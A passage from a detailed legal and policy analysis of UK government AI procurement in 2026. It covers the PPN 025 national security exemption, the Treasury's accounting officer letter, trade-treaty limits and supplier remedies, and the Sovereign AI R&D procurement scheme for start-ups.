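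A month later Burnham broke that department up, and the government does not appear to have said who took over the role. The Cabinet Office has the best claim because it took over AI strategy. But according to *Machinery of Government changes*, the enlarged business department now supports innovative firms, and the culture department has the Government Digital Service. In August, the civil service's page for buyers, Procurement Pathway's *PPN 025*, still named the science department as the lead on AI. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the steel team's department changed too, but its successor is clear because the business department survived under a longer name.

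The uncertainty is awkward because the policy depends on early consultation, though a buyer can presumably find the right officials by asking around. Elizabeth Williams, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, noted that the published documents did not fully explain how the government would staff the Sector Leads or exactly what counted as "early". She took "early" to mean the planning stage, before the purchase is launched.

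### The three actions and the nine steps

Under PPN 025, departments should identify relevant purchases, consult the Sector Lead about them, and use the exemption where they can justify it. The guidance divides this process into nine steps. For example, the Home Office might want AI software to detect fraudulent passport photographs and expect to pay £8 million over four years. The purchase would be covered because the software handles biometric records.

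1. The Home Office finds the project in its list of planned purchases and checks it against the thresholds.
2. It contacts the Sector Lead for AI, who can also help if officials are unsure whether the guidance applies.
3. It studies the market and starts on a commercial strategy. If only one company in the world makes adequate software, the Home Office needs to know that now.
4. It identifies the national security risks and collects evidence for them. The supplier might be able to withdraw the service, for instance, or a foreign government might be able to demand the data.
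5. It checks whether the Act's full rules apply at all. The contract might qualify for another exemption, such as the one for research and development.
6. It compares ways of dealing with the risks. Stricter contract terms may be enough, or extra marks for jobs and skills may suit the project better. Officials can try out their ideas on commercial experts in the Cabinet Office.
7. It decides whether the evidence justifies using the national security exemption. The Cabinet Office expects commercial staff, lawyers and the official in charge of the project to decide together, and describes the justification as "a sliding scale of risk", seldom a plain yes or no.
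8. It checks which trade agreements cover the purchase and whether their own exceptions would allow what it wants to do.
9. It takes legal advice on the launch and records its decision, including whether it is setting aside the whole Act or only certain parts, such as the duty to publish notices.

The exemption is a late step in the process, and a department can follow the guidance faithfully and still run an ordinary international competition. But parts of the guidance lean towards using the exemption. The Cabinet Office asks departments to consider whether failing to use it could expose the government to avoidable risks, and to understand the consequences of ignoring a Sector Lead.

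The guidance does not prescribe how the Home Office should choose a supplier if it uses the exemption, which Osborne Clarke pointed out leaves wide discretion. The department could hold a smaller competition or go straight to one company. The Cabinet Office gives the example that a department could "restrict potential suppliers to UK based suppliers only", if it can justify this and still meet its other duties under the Act. "UK based" does not have to mean British-owned, and Palantir has a British subsidiary.

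The process will do little to speed up procurement, which Livermore also promised in March. An exempt contract can skip the formal stages of a competition, but only after the department has consulted the Sector Lead, gathered evidence and taken advice on the treaties. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, expected in its briefing *Procurement Policy Notes* (2026) that this guidance and a separate note on bringing services in-house would make procurement more complex. A department in a hurry may find it easier to use one of the Act's ordinary grounds for a direct award, as the Ministry of Defence did with Palantir.

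### The Treasury's letter

Much of the policy's force comes from the "Dear Accounting Officer" letter (DAO 06/26) that the Treasury sent on the same day. Accounting officers answer to Parliament, and the easiest purchase to defend there is usually the cheapest one that works. An officer who paid more for a British product could expect hard questions.

HM Treasury's *Protection of the UK’s national security through public procurement* (2026) gives that official an answer. The Treasury defines value for money as the best use of public resources to achieve a proposal's objectives, and ministers decide those objectives. If the only objective is to detect false passport photographs, a £9 million British system is worse value than an equally accurate American one for £8 million. If ministers also want Britain to be able to maintain such a system in a crisis, the extra £1 million pays for that ability,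 and the accounting officer can weigh whether it is worth the price.

The letter asks accounting officers to consider how domestic capability contributes to national security and secure supply chains, the long-term benefits of supporting critical and emerging sectors, and the effect on growth, jobs and skills in Britain. It also points to a passage in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising spending, that sometimes allows a proposal to make supply by British businesses an objective in its own right. These considerations do not override a minister's other objectives, and officials must apply them within procurement law and Britain's treaty obligations.

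In its most forceful sentence, the letter says that a department that does not wish to follow a Sector Lead's advice is "likely" to be making a "novel, contentious and repercussive" purchase, which requires Treasury consent. These are standard terms in the rules on public spending. Departments can approve most of their own purchases, but they have to ask the Treasury about spending that is unusual, likely to cause controversy, or liable to have costly effects elsewhere in the public sector. Buying software is not in itself any of these. The Treasury seems to reason that a department that rejects the advice is departing from a government-wide policy, and that others may follow.

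Williams described the Sector Leads' role as mainly that of a "facilitator", with the buyer deciding whether to use the exemption. This is correct in law, but the Treasury has made it harder for the buyer to reject a lead's advice than to accept it. If the lead recommends keeping a contract for British suppliers and the Home Office agrees, it needs no extra consent under the letter. If the Home Office disagrees, it probably has to explain its decision to the Treasury and wait for a reply, so many officials will prefer to agree. The same rule should apply when a lead advises that a foreign supplier is the safer choice, but ministers did not create the role with that in mind.

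### Growth and security as grounds

Paragraph 27 of the guidance poses the main legal difficulty. It allows a department to apply the exemption only in the interests of national security and states, "Other interests are irrelevant." The Cabinet Office says, as an example, that a buyer "cannot use the exemption to secure economic benefits for itself". On the same day, the Treasury asked officials to consider growth and jobs when judging value for money.

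Ministers have also linked national security with support for the British economy. In March Ward said the reforms were about using government spending "to support British jobs, protect our national security and grow our economy". In June Healey, then defence secretary and now chancellor, told a trade union conference that the government would use security exemptions so that British companies won more defence contracts over foreign competitors, according to Morning Star's *Defence Secretary says he will ensure British contracts at GMB conference* (2026).

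The clearest case came six days after the guidance was published. Jayne Kirkham, a Labour MP, complained that a Danish yard had narrowly beaten Falmouth docks, in her constituency, to a contract to maintain the polar research ship Sir David Attenborough. She asked Ward to confirm that British yards would now have priority for British work. In Hansard's *Public Procurement* (2026), he replied that the case showed "why the guidance is so necessary", and that the government's steps would bring more contracts and jobs to constituencies like hers. Neither identified a threat to national security from repairing a research ship in Denmark, a NATO ally. There may be one, because the Cabinet Office argues that the navy will need British yards in wartime and that yards without work close. But the department buying the repairs would have to support that argument with evidence, and could not include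 the apprenticeships Kirkham hoped for.

The government answers that economic security can itself be part of national security. Under paragraph 27, a buyer may use the exemption to protect infrastructure and activities that are critical to the working or stability of the economy. This is reasonable. If banks and power networks rely on computing that a foreign government could order its companies to switch off, keeping a British alternative in business protects the country. Doing so will also provide jobs, but they need not be the reason for the decision.

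How widely the argument applies is less certain. The government's earlier *Guidance* on exempted contracts, in the version updated in October 2025, already contained nearly the same passage, so the idea of economic security predates this policy. But the examples in that version were narrow: access to secret sites connected with Bank of England banknotes, classified details of banknote design, and confidential advice on a bank that might fail. Each of these contracts needs secrecy or restricted access, and none involves giving work to an industry so that it survives.

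The June guidance omits these examples and adds that national security includes "continuous challenges which gradually erode" it. A department could use that phrase to argue that the slow loss of British AI companies is a security problem. The Cabinet Office does not say how much erosion is enough to justify using the exemption, or what effect a single £8 million contract would need to have on that erosion.

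The Home Office probably cannot count jobs at a software company in Leeds as a reason for using the exemption. The sentence just before the example rules out all interests other than national security, and employment in Leeds is one of those. The words "for itself" in the example leave some room for doubt, because the jobs benefit Leeds and not the Home Office. DWF reads the rule strictly and advises that the rationale for using the exemption "cannot include protecting the economic interests of UK companies".

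The better defence of the policy is that a department makes two decisions. It first decides whether to take the contract outside the Act, based only on national security. It then decides whether the purchase is a good use of public money, and may consider jobs and growth, as the Treasury asks. On this view the two documents do not contradict each other, because they apply to different decisions. The Cabinet Office also lists other tools for shaping a market, including the marks for social value, which are meant to reward local jobs.

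This works in principle, but the same officials will often write both justifications for a purchase. Suppose the Home Office's business case describes 60 new jobs at length, while its record of the exemption contains two paragraphs about supply risk. An American company seeking the contract could argue that jobs were the real reason. It could also ask why the Home Office had not used contract terms to manage the supply risk, an option the guidance suggests considering. The Cabinet Office tells departments to record their reasons at the time of the decision, so a stronger case written after a complaint would not help much. The company's lawyers would certainly quote ministers' speeches too, although speeches do not decide individual contracts.

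The Treasury's rule on consent creates a further weakness. The exemption depends on what the buyer itself "considers". If the Home Office had doubts but used the exemption mainly to avoid asking the Treasury for permission, a competitor could argue that the Home Office had never made the judgement the Act requires.

Departments have some protection because the Act does not define national security. Crowell & Moring's *What Defence Contractors Need To Know About the New UK Procurement Act* concluded that buyers could therefore apply the exemption "flexibly". Bevan Brittan advised suppliers to check whether a buyer had read the exemption too broadly or given too few reasons, and to consider a challenge in suitable cases. Trade agreements limit departments more, since section 90 of the Act still forbids discrimination against treaty state suppliers when a contract is exempt.

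A department is therefore likely to have a strong argument for using the exemption when it buys computing capacity that the country could not do without and a foreign supplier could cut off. The argument is likely to be weak for ordinary office software that several allied countries sell and the department could replace in a few months. The government can use the exemption for particular contracts, but it is too narrow to justify a general policy of buying British AI.

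### The search for an AI contract that used the exemption

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have named any AI contract that used the exemption under the new guidance. When it launched the policy, it listed several recent deals with British firms in *Government procurement to prioritise national security*, including deals for AI tools to help the tax authority find errors and a digital platform to support RAF pilots in flight. All the deals came before the guidance, and the government did not say that any of them had relied on the exemption. It announced the £5 billion total for such contracts "separately" from the guidance.

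The same announcement included AI tutoring tools for schools. Six British organisations were to share £1.8 million, an average of £300,000 each, which is far below the £5 million threshold. It would also be hard to classify tutoring tools as a matter of national security.

Haigh referred in August to "existing use of this exemption in the defence sector", so departments do use it, though she gave no AI example. Palantir's defence contract is not an example of its use, because it was a direct award under the Act.

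It is too early to conclude that the guidance has had no effect. A department that started planning a £5 million purchase in July could easily still be choosing a supplier in December. There may also be contracts that nobody outside government knows about. A department that exempts a contract from the Act's publication rules does not have to issue a notice naming the supplier, and competitors cannot challenge a contract they never hear about.

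## When trade treaties allow a contract to be kept for British firms

A department that takes a contract outside the Procurement Act still has to comply with Britain's trade agreements. The Cabinet Office expects that these agreements may cover most of the purchases PPN 025 applies to. For those purchases, a department that wants only British bidders needs an exception in the treaty as well as an exemption in the Act.

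### The agreements and the AI purchases they cover

The GPA is the most important of these treaties. Besides the United States, the EU and Japan, its members include Canada, South Korea and Australia, according to the UK Government's *Procurement Policy Note*. China is not a member, so a British department can usually reject a Chinese company's tender without relying on an exemption, although the official *Guidance* on treaty state suppliers advises buyers to think carefully before they do. American companies, whose market position prompted much of the new policy, do have rights under the GPA.

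Each member opens only the contracts covered by its own list of buyers, goods and services. The Cabinet Office's *The United Kingdom’s Revised Coverage Schedule to the Agreement on Government Procurement* (2021) lists the health department, NHS England, NHS trusts and "computer and related services", which should cover most AI software. For central government, it applies to contracts worth at least 130,000 special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. This is equivalent to the Act's threshold of about £135,000.

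A foreign company can rely on the list of services only if its own government has opened the same kind of service, so an American company would have to check this before complaining. Britain also closes the contracts of councils, police forces and similar bodies to American suppliers, because it does not accept that the United States gives British companies satisfactory access in return. A police force can therefore prefer a British AI company to an American one without breaching the GPA, but a hospital trust cannot.

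| Buyer and purchase | American company | German company |
|---|---|---|
| Health department or NHS trust buying AI software | Treaty rights from about £135,000, if the US has opened the same service | Treaty rights from about £135,000 |
| Council or police force buying AI software | No GPA rights | Treaty rights from about £208,000 |
| Ministry of Defence buying software for military operations | Generally no treaty rights | Generally no treaty rights |

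The German company can also use the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA). The TCA's procurement chapter, *Title VI Public Procurement*, includes most of the GPA's rules and their exceptions, and adds further rules. *Annex 25 Public Procurement* adds buyers and services that the GPA does not cover, such as gas networks and education, but excludes human health services. The NHS could not use that exclusion for most of its AI, because software that reads a patient's records is a computer service, not a health service.

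Britain's other trade agreements repeat much of this. Its schedules for Australia (DFAT, *Australia-UK FTA Annex 16A Schedule of the United Kingdom*) and India (UK Government, *Schedule of the United Kingdom*) use the same central government threshold. These agreements matter most for suppliers from countries outside the GPA, such as India. Albert Sanchez-Graells concluded in *UK Regulation after Brexit Revisited* that Britain's trade commitments rule out an expansive "Buy British" policy.

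### How section 90 applies the treaties

Treaties bind governments, and a company cannot normally sue over one in a British court. Part 7 of the *Procurement Act 2023* therefore turns treaty commitments into a domestic duty. Under section 90, a buyer may not discriminate against a treaty state supplier "in carrying out a procurement". Parliament wrote "procurement" rather than "covered procurement", so the duty applies even when a contract is exempt from most of the Act.

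A buyer discriminates against a supplier from a treaty state if it treats that supplier less favourably than a British company, or one from another treaty state, because of the supplier's link with its own country or lack of a link with Britain. The suppliers being compared must be in materially similar circumstances. The duty not to discriminate also applies to the origin of what a supplier sells, so a department cannot mark down a British reseller for offering American software.

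Under section 89, a company is a treaty state supplier only to the extent that an agreement gives it rights over the particular purchase. If the treaty's own security exception applies, the company has no such rights, and section 90 should not protect it. The department's case then depends on the wording of that exception.

### The security exception, part by part

Article III.1 of the GPA lets a government take any action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Those interests must relate to buying weapons and other military supplies, or to purchases that are "indispensable for national security" or for defence (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement*, 2019).

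No World Trade Organization (WTO) panel appears to have ruled on this sentence, so lawyers rely on rulings about similar words in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. WTO's *Russia* (2019) was the first of these rulings. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Russia replied that a panel had no power to examine a decision about national security. The panel disagreed and examined the decision, but ruled for Russia because its relations with Ukraine amounted to an emergency.

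The panel treated an *essential* security interest as narrower than a security interest. An essential interest had to concern the "quintessential functions of the state", such as protecting the population from external threats and keeping public order. The Cabinet Office's guidance repeats that phrase. A government may largely decide for itself what its essential security interests are, but it has to describe them clearly and in good faith. The survival of a promising software company would not qualify by itself, but the country's ability to keep its hospitals running during a conflict might.

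The words "it considers" give a government some freedom to decide what is *necessary*. The 2019 panel asked only whether Russia's measures could plausibly protect the interest it had named. Even so, in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) read the ruling as denying governments the power to decide the whole question alone and making it possible for later panels to review abuses.

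The Cabinet Office is stricter than the panel was. It advises that an action is likely to be necessary only if the department has first considered and ruled out "less trade restrictive measures". That test is not in Article III.1 and is closer to how WTO panels apply the general exceptions. But the advice is sensible while nobody knows how a court would read Article III.1, because a department that has written down why stricter contract terms would not work will be in a better position before any judge.

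The word *indispensable* is likely to cause the most trouble. The phrase "it considers" applies to the action a government takes, so a panel would probably decide for itself whether the purchase is indispensable, just as the 2019 panel decided whether there was an emergency. In 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no war or emergency of the kind the GATT requires. The GPA does not require an emergency, which helps Britain, but a purchase can be useful to national security without being indispensable to it.

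Article III.2 contains the general exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect intellectual property, public morals, order or safety, or human, animal or plant life or health. They also allow measures relating to the goods or services of disabled people, charities and prison labour. Under these exceptions, a government cannot decide for itself whether a measure is necessary, and it must not use the measure for arbitrary discrimination or as "a disguised restriction on international trade". Privacy is not on the list, although it is among the exceptions in the WTO's agreement on services.

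### An £8 million system for patient records

Suppose the health department expects to pay £8 million for an AI system that summarises patient records and picks out people who need urgent treatment. It exempts the contract from the Act on national security grounds and invites bids only from "UK-based" suppliers. An American company, a German company and the British subsidiary of a second American company all object.

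The department can point to the risk that a foreign government will order the supplier to hand over millions of people's records, or to switch the system off during a dispute. Protecting the population from such pressure is plausibly an essential security interest.

Its choice of remedy is harder to defend. If "UK-based" means established in Britain, the American subsidiary can bid and has no grounds to complain. But American law can require American companies to produce data they control abroad, and the subsidiary's parent may control the data the subsidiary holds. The rule would then exclude the German company while admitting a supplier exposed to the risk the department fears. If "UK-based" means British-owned, the rule fits the risk better but conflicts with Article IV.2 of the GPA, which forbids a buyer to treat a locally established company worse because it is foreign-owned.

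All three companies could also point out that the government has just extended Palantir's NHS contract until 2029 and relies on the terms of that contract to protect patients' data. If those terms are good enough for the national platform, the department needs to explain why they would not be good enough for a smaller system. It might answer that it wants to avoid becoming more dependent on American suppliers. That is a reasonable policy, but the extension makes it look less necessary.

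The department would then have to show that the purchase was indispensable for national security. A system that summarises records to speed up treatment is mainly for healthcare. The department would have a much stronger case for a system that warned of a biological attack. It could not rely instead on the exception for human health in Article III.2, because it would have to prove that excluding foreign companies was necessary to protect patients' health, and the threat it has described is to their data.

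The department would therefore probably lose the argument about the treaty, but the companies might still not get the contract or any money.

### What the three companies can do about it

The most important obstacle is section 100(6) of the *Procurement Act 2023*, which stops a company from using Part 9, the part on remedies, to enforce section 90 unless the purchase is covered procurement. If the department has validly exempted its £8 million contract, it still has a duty not to discriminate, but the American and German companies cannot claim damages under the Act if it breaks that duty.

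They could ask for judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a public body's decision. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance remedies* distinguishes this from claims under Part 9. A judge could cancel the decision to admit only UK-based bidders. But courts rarely award damages in judicial review, so a company that discovered the problem after the work was finished would gain little.

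Article XVIII of the GPA requires members to give suppliers an effective way to challenge a breach, with rapid interim measures and either corrective action or compensation. If the treaty covers a contract and no exception applies, another government could argue that Britain fails to meet this requirement by offering only judicial review.

The companies would do better to challenge the exemption. If a court agreed that the department had never properly considered national security, or had really acted to protect jobs, the contract would be covered procurement and Part 9 would apply. The companies would normally have to start proceedings within 30 days of when they knew, or should have known, what had happened.

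In an ordinary competition, a claim brought and notified during the standstill automatically stops the department from signing. The exempt contract may have no award notice or standstill, in which case the companies would have to ask the court for an interim order to suspend the purchase. The judge would weigh the public interest in lawful contracts against that in avoiding delay, and consider whether damages would compensate the companies adequately. The High Court first considered this test in a claim by ParkingEye, a car park operator, against two Welsh NHS bodies, according to TLT's *The Procurement Act 2023 and the changes for automatic suspension in practice*. Because that case concerned parking, it gives the health department little guidance on how a judge would treat patient records and national security.

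If the department had already signed the contract, the court could award damages. It would have to set the contract aside if the department had failed to publish a required award notice and so denied the companies a proper chance to challenge the award earlier. A department that relies on a doubtful exemption to avoid publishing notices runs a real risk of this. The court could still leave the contract in place for an overriding public interest, such as keeping a public service running. It could also hear sensitive evidence in closed session, without the companies present.

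The three companies would not be in the same position:

- The American company faces an extra obstacle if the winner is small. Britain's GPA schedule denies American, Japanese, South Korean and Australian companies the treaty's right of review when they contest an award to an SME from another member. Britain says it will lift this once those countries stop favouring their own small businesses. The American company may therefore have no claim under Part 9 against an award to a British company with 100 staff. It could try to avoid the problem by challenging the UK-only rule before the department chooses a winner.
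- The German company has no such restriction. It has the simplest claim, because the rule excludes it entirely and it can rely on both the GPA and the TCA.
- The American subsidiary counts as a UK supplier if it is not a treaty state supplier, and Part 9 is open to UK suppliers too. If the exemption failed and the department had excluded it for being foreign-owned, it could rely on the Act's ordinary duty to treat suppliers alike.

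The companies' governments could also take up the complaint. The United States could start a WTO dispute under the GPA, and the EU could do the same or use the TCA's own procedure. Neither is likely to do so over one £8 million contract. A successful case would put pressure on Britain to change its practice, but the companies would receive no money.

The GPA's definition of a "measure" includes administrative guidance, so the United States or the EU could complain about PPN 025 itself without waiting for a contract. Britain's best defence would be that the guidance tells departments to decide case by case and to respect the treaties. The Cabinet Office therefore had good reason to make the guidance more cautious than ministers' statements.

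### A battlefield planning tool

Different rules apply if the Ministry of Defence spends the same £8 million on AI that helps commanders plan attacks. According to the *Guidance*, trade agreements do not cover most types of defence and security contract defined in section 7 of the Act. For those contracts, the ministry may exclude foreign companies, including treaty state suppliers, and may bar a British winner from subcontracting work to them. A contract for an attack-planning tool should be one of these, so the ministry would not normally need Article III.

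Britain opened very little of its military buying to foreign firms. When the Ministry of Defence buys goods for defence purposes, the GPA covers items such as umbrellas, musical instruments and most furniture, but not computers. The British schedule to the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, also limits the defence purchases it covers to "non-sensitive and non-warlike materials", according to *Annex 15-A*, published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat.

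A German-owned company established in Britain might still have an argument. Article 288 of the TCA protects such companies in "any procurement", including purchases that the treaty does not otherwise cover. This protection is subject to the GPA's security exception, which the ministry should be able to rely on here, because a planning tool is clearly for national defence and a supplier that might withdraw it in wartime is an obvious danger.

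The treaties therefore probably did not stop the ministry from reserving its £240.6 million contract for British companies instead of choosing Palantir. The obstacle was its existing dependence on Palantir's software. The ministry has less freedom when its purchases are less military. For example, an AI tool that answers staff questions about pensions may not be excluded from the treaties, so officials would have to check which agreements cover it.

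### Lawful ways to favour British suppliers

Departments can help British companies without relying on a security exception, but most of the ways to do so are weaker than ministers would like.

The simplest option is to reserve a small contract for UK suppliers. The trade agreements generally do not apply to contracts below the thresholds, and a department may limit these to suppliers based in the UK or in one region or county. A start-up could win a £100,000 pilot this way without competing against a large American company bidding from its US headquarters. But Article 288 still applies, so the department must admit an EU-owned company established in Britain on the same terms as a British-owned one.

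A department cannot use this method for a large purchase by splitting it into small contracts. The £8 million system would need about 60 contracts of just under £135,000 each, and the GPA forbids buyers to divide a purchase to avoid its rules. Options also count towards a contract's value, so if the pilot contract includes an option to use the software nationally for another £3 million, it is a £3.1 million purchase from the start. The Act exempts research contracts, and the treaties generally leave them out too.

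For larger contracts, a department can use the social value part of the score. The TCA allows buyers to consider social and environmental matters if they announce this at the start and follow the treaty's other rules. A department could give marks for training apprentices, but not simply for having a headquarters in Leeds. An American company could earn those marks by hiring apprentices there.

A department that gives bidders marks for creating jobs in Britain may breach the GPA's ban on "offsets", even if it rewards every bidder equally. The GPA defines offsets as conditions that encourage "local development", for example by requiring domestic content or investment, and the ban does not depend on whether foreign companies can meet them. The Cabinet Office nevertheless suggests social value criteria as a way to "boost jobs and industry". A department would be safer rewarding good training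 or fair employment without saying where the work must be done, but then a foreign company might earn the marks with staff abroad.

Security requirements would deal with the health department's problem more directly than requiring a British supplier. The department could require every bidder to store records in Britain, use staff with security clearance, leave the encryption keys with the NHS, and let the NHS take over the software if the supplier withdrew. Any company that can comply may bid. The department may also require experience, but under Article 281 of the TCA it cannot require bidders to have gained that experience in Britain. It would have to accept a German company's work with hospital records in Munich.

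A tougher requirement would be that no foreign government can legally compel the supplier to hand over the data. This would exclude many American companies without mentioning nationality. The department could argue that exposure to foreign orders is a material difference between suppliers, which section 90 lets it consider. An American company would reply that it is exposed only because it is American, and that section 90 is meant to prevent such treatment. Both arguments are reasonable, and no British court appears to have ruled on the question.

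### Other countries' preferences and the risk of retaliation

Supporters of the British policy can fairly say that other governments favour their own companies. The Buy American Act has given domestic goods a preference in American federal buying since 1933, though the United States waives it for GPA members on the contracts it has opened to them. The United States also sets some contracts aside for its own small businesses, which is one reason Britain restricted American companies' right of review. In 2026 the European Commission proposed favouring European products in public buying in some strategic industries. If Britain alone stayed open to foreign suppliers, its companies would face more competition at home while losing customers abroad.

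But this is a stronger argument for negotiating with the EU than for copying it. The EU and Britain have made each other the same promises under the GPA and the TCA. If an EU preference shut British companies out of contracts those agreements cover, Britain could complain. Its position would be weaker if its own departments had been using a broad idea of economic security to exclude German software. British companies would benefit more if the EU agreed to treat their products as European under its new rules, and the EU has less reason to agree if Britain is closing its own market.

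The treaties limit retaliation. Under Article XX of the GPA, a country that wins a procurement dispute can suspend its obligations under the GPA but not those under other WTO agreements. If the United States won a dispute against Britain, it could close federal contracts to British companies but could not lawfully raise tariffs on whisky in response. This limit offers Britain less protection in practice, because the Trump administration has imposed tariffs without waiting for the WTO's permission. The WTO's appeal body has also had too few judges to hear cases since the end of 2019, so a government that loses can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

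Under section 92 of the Act, ministers can change procurement rules in response to a dispute under a trade agreement, if Parliament approves. For example, they could remove another country's access to British contracts. The power does not cover disputes under the TCA.

Losing access would hurt the companies that the policy is supposed to help. A British start-up that sells software to the NHS has one very large customer at home, but to keep growing it will probably need to sell to hospitals or governments abroad, where it will be the foreign bidder relying on the same treaties. An established defence contractor has less to lose, because the GPA covers little military equipment. The case for keeping a contract British is therefore strongest in defence, where Britain has promised other countries the least, and much weaker in ordinary public services, where most AI start-ups would hope to find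 their next customers.

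## The Sovereign AI scheme that buys research from start-ups

A department can usually reserve a research contract for British companies without making a national security case, because research contracts are exempt from most of the Procurement Act and the trade agreements generally exclude them. In 2026 the government set up the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme to award such contracts to AI start-ups, and announced the first two winners on 2 December.

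Sovereign AI, the unit that runs the scheme, started in April with £500 million and mainly buys shares in companies. Its first three investments were in Callosum, Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Under the procurement scheme, the unit instead buys research from a company, which builds a prototype for a problem that a department has described and tests it with the people who would use it.

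### How £80 million became £180 million

The science department, DSIT, consulted companies in April, before settling the scheme's design, and gave them until 16 May to reply. *Request for Information*, Stotles' copy of the notice, gives a total of £80 million for contracts worth up to £5 million each and lasting 12 to 24 months. Global Government Forum reported the total as £96 million, which includes VAT at 20 per cent, and said the contracts would run from about 3 July 2026 to March 2030. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that the aim was to move "at the pace of the fastest customer".

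Healey opened the first competitions on 31 August with up to £100 million. If that figure includes VAT, it is barely more than DSIT had planned in April. But the largest possible contract had doubled to £10 million.

The larger increase came in the autumn. In September, Sovereign AI's application page, *Offer Beyond Investment*, still gave the total as up to £100 million, but Sovereign AI had changed it to £180 million by the time of the first awards. No minister appears to have explained the extra £80 million, and it does not match the increase reported for the October Budget. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reported £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, as part of a package that Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put at more than £700 million. The Treasury may have added that £60 million to money the unit already had. It may also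 have moved funds from investment to procurement, in which case start-ups gained less than £80 million overall.

The first contracts came five months after DSIT's estimated start date but only three months after the competitions opened. The NHS expects to need about 18 months to choose a successor to Palantir. The next round of the scheme opens on 7 December.

### What a small company gains

Because the scheme sets no minimum turnover or reserves, a start-up with annual sales of £300,000 can apply for a project worth £1 million. The government therefore accepts a greater risk that its supplier will go out of business. If a company fails halfway through a prototype, the department loses some money and an experiment, but if a company running a live service fails, the public could lose that service.

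Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and Sovereign AI expects most to be worth between £1 million and £3 million. If an engineer costs £100,000 a year, a £2 million contract pays for 13 engineers for 18 months, with almost nothing left for computing. That is substantial income for a company of eight people, and it makes bidding more worthwhile. If a bid costs £30,000 to prepare, that is 1.5 per cent of the value of a £2 million contract. Sovereign AI says it has also shortened the application. Payment in advance is not automatic, but it helps companies that cannot cover months of salaries before the government pays their first invoice.

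The scheme is open to start-ups and SMEs that are registered in the UK and build their AI there. Registration does not show who owns a company. Sovereign AI's staff assess applications against published criteria, together with the departments involved and independent technical experts. The departments' role is important because outside experts can judge whether an idea is technically sound but are less likely to know whether officials would use it.

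There are four challenges so far:

- **NHS productivity**, with the health department: AI that automates work, coordinates care and supports decisions.
- **Defence**, with the Ministry of Defence: AI that works on vehicles and other equipment, and for soldiers fighting on foot, including where they have no connection to a network. Sovereign AI says defence has "critical gaps" in AI that runs on equipment in the field.
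- **Computing efficiency**, with the business department and the Scaling Inference Lab of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research: new hardware or software that gets more work out of the AI Research Resource, the public network of AI supercomputers.
- **AI agents**, with the National Cyber Security Centre: ways for an organisation's head of security to judge the risk of using a particular AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) for a particular job, or to reduce that risk.

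In the fourth challenge, Sovereign AI prefers solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software. The public benefits if every hospital and council can use the result, but this preference suits founders less well, because a company that gives away its main product needs something else to sell, such as support or a paid version.

### Why research is exempt

An ordinary competition works best when a buyer can describe what it wants and compare offers to supply it. With research, nobody yet knows whether the idea will work, so the lowest price or the most detailed promise is a poor basis for choosing. Paragraph 22 of Schedule 2 to the Act therefore exempts contracts for research and development services. A buyer can still hold a competition, as Sovereign AI does, but it can set most of the rules itself.

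The scheme very probably relies on paragraph 22, although neither the launch announcement nor Sovereign AI's descriptions of the scheme mention it. Even the smallest contract, at £250,000, is nearly twice the threshold at which the Act's full rules begin for central government. Under those rules, Sovereign AI would normally have to let American and German companies bid from home for any work the treaties cover. Sovereign AI also describes the work as "pre-commercial R&D", which is the language of the exemption. DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* cites paragraph 22 for another of the department's programmes, AI tutoring tools for schools.

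In that notice DSIT concluded that its purchase was "not subject to the Procurement Act 2023". This is slightly overstated, because the section 90 duty not to discriminate still applies, though it has little effect on research that the treaties don't cover. But if a court decided that a department had bought an ordinary software service and called it research, the treaties and the Act's full rules could apply.

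The exemption stops when the buyer is paying mainly to use a product rather than to find out whether it works. Without that limit, departments could avoid competition by describing every new purchase as an experiment. The GPA contains a similar limit. It lets a buyer go straight to one supplier for a prototype or first product developed under a research contract, including the quantity needed for field tests, but not for larger production runs meant to make the product commercially viable.

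The scheme's designers have tried to limit it to research. In its April notice, DSIT asked for a demonstrator that proves a concept and said it did not want a final commercial product. Ministers have been less careful about this distinction. The Cabinet Office's announcement of the first awards, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), promised that British troops "will get new AI" for the toughest frontline conditions. Soldiers can test a prototype in the field under a research contract, but if they come to depend on it in operations, the ministry will find it harder to justify calling the purchase research.

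### Who owns the results, and whether the money is a subsidy

Under DSIT's April notice, a company keeps its background intellectual property, which it owned before the project, such as existing software, and its foreground property, which it creates during the project. It may sell both to anyone, but the government keeps the right to use the foreground property. DSIT said it needed this right to comply with procurement law and to retain knowledge.

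Owning the results may be worth more to a start-up than the fee. If a government department owned a company's only product, investors would be unlikely to value the company highly, and it would need permission to sell the product to a hospital in Munich. The government's right to use the results helps make the arrangement a purchase, because the government gets something for its money. Innovate UK's earlier proof-of-concept competition, *Sovereign AI*, instead offered grants towards eligible costs and was open to UK-registered businesses of any size.

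The Subsidy Control Act 2022 still applies to contracts that are exempt from procurement law. The Act broadly defines a subsidy as public money that gives particular businesses an advantage they could not have obtained on market terms and that could affect competition, investment or trade. A department that pays a fair price for research gives no such advantage. A competition helps show that the price was fair, but this one excludes large companies that might have offered a lower price.

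The intellectual property terms are the hardest part to defend. DSIT wrote that the government "is not intended to capture any economic value" from the property. A private customer that paid the whole cost of developing a product would usually want to own it, take a share of later sales or pay less. If the government pays the whole cost and gets only the right to use the product, a rival company could argue that the government has overpaid and that the excess is a subsidy. The rival could then ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears subsidy disputes, to review the decision.

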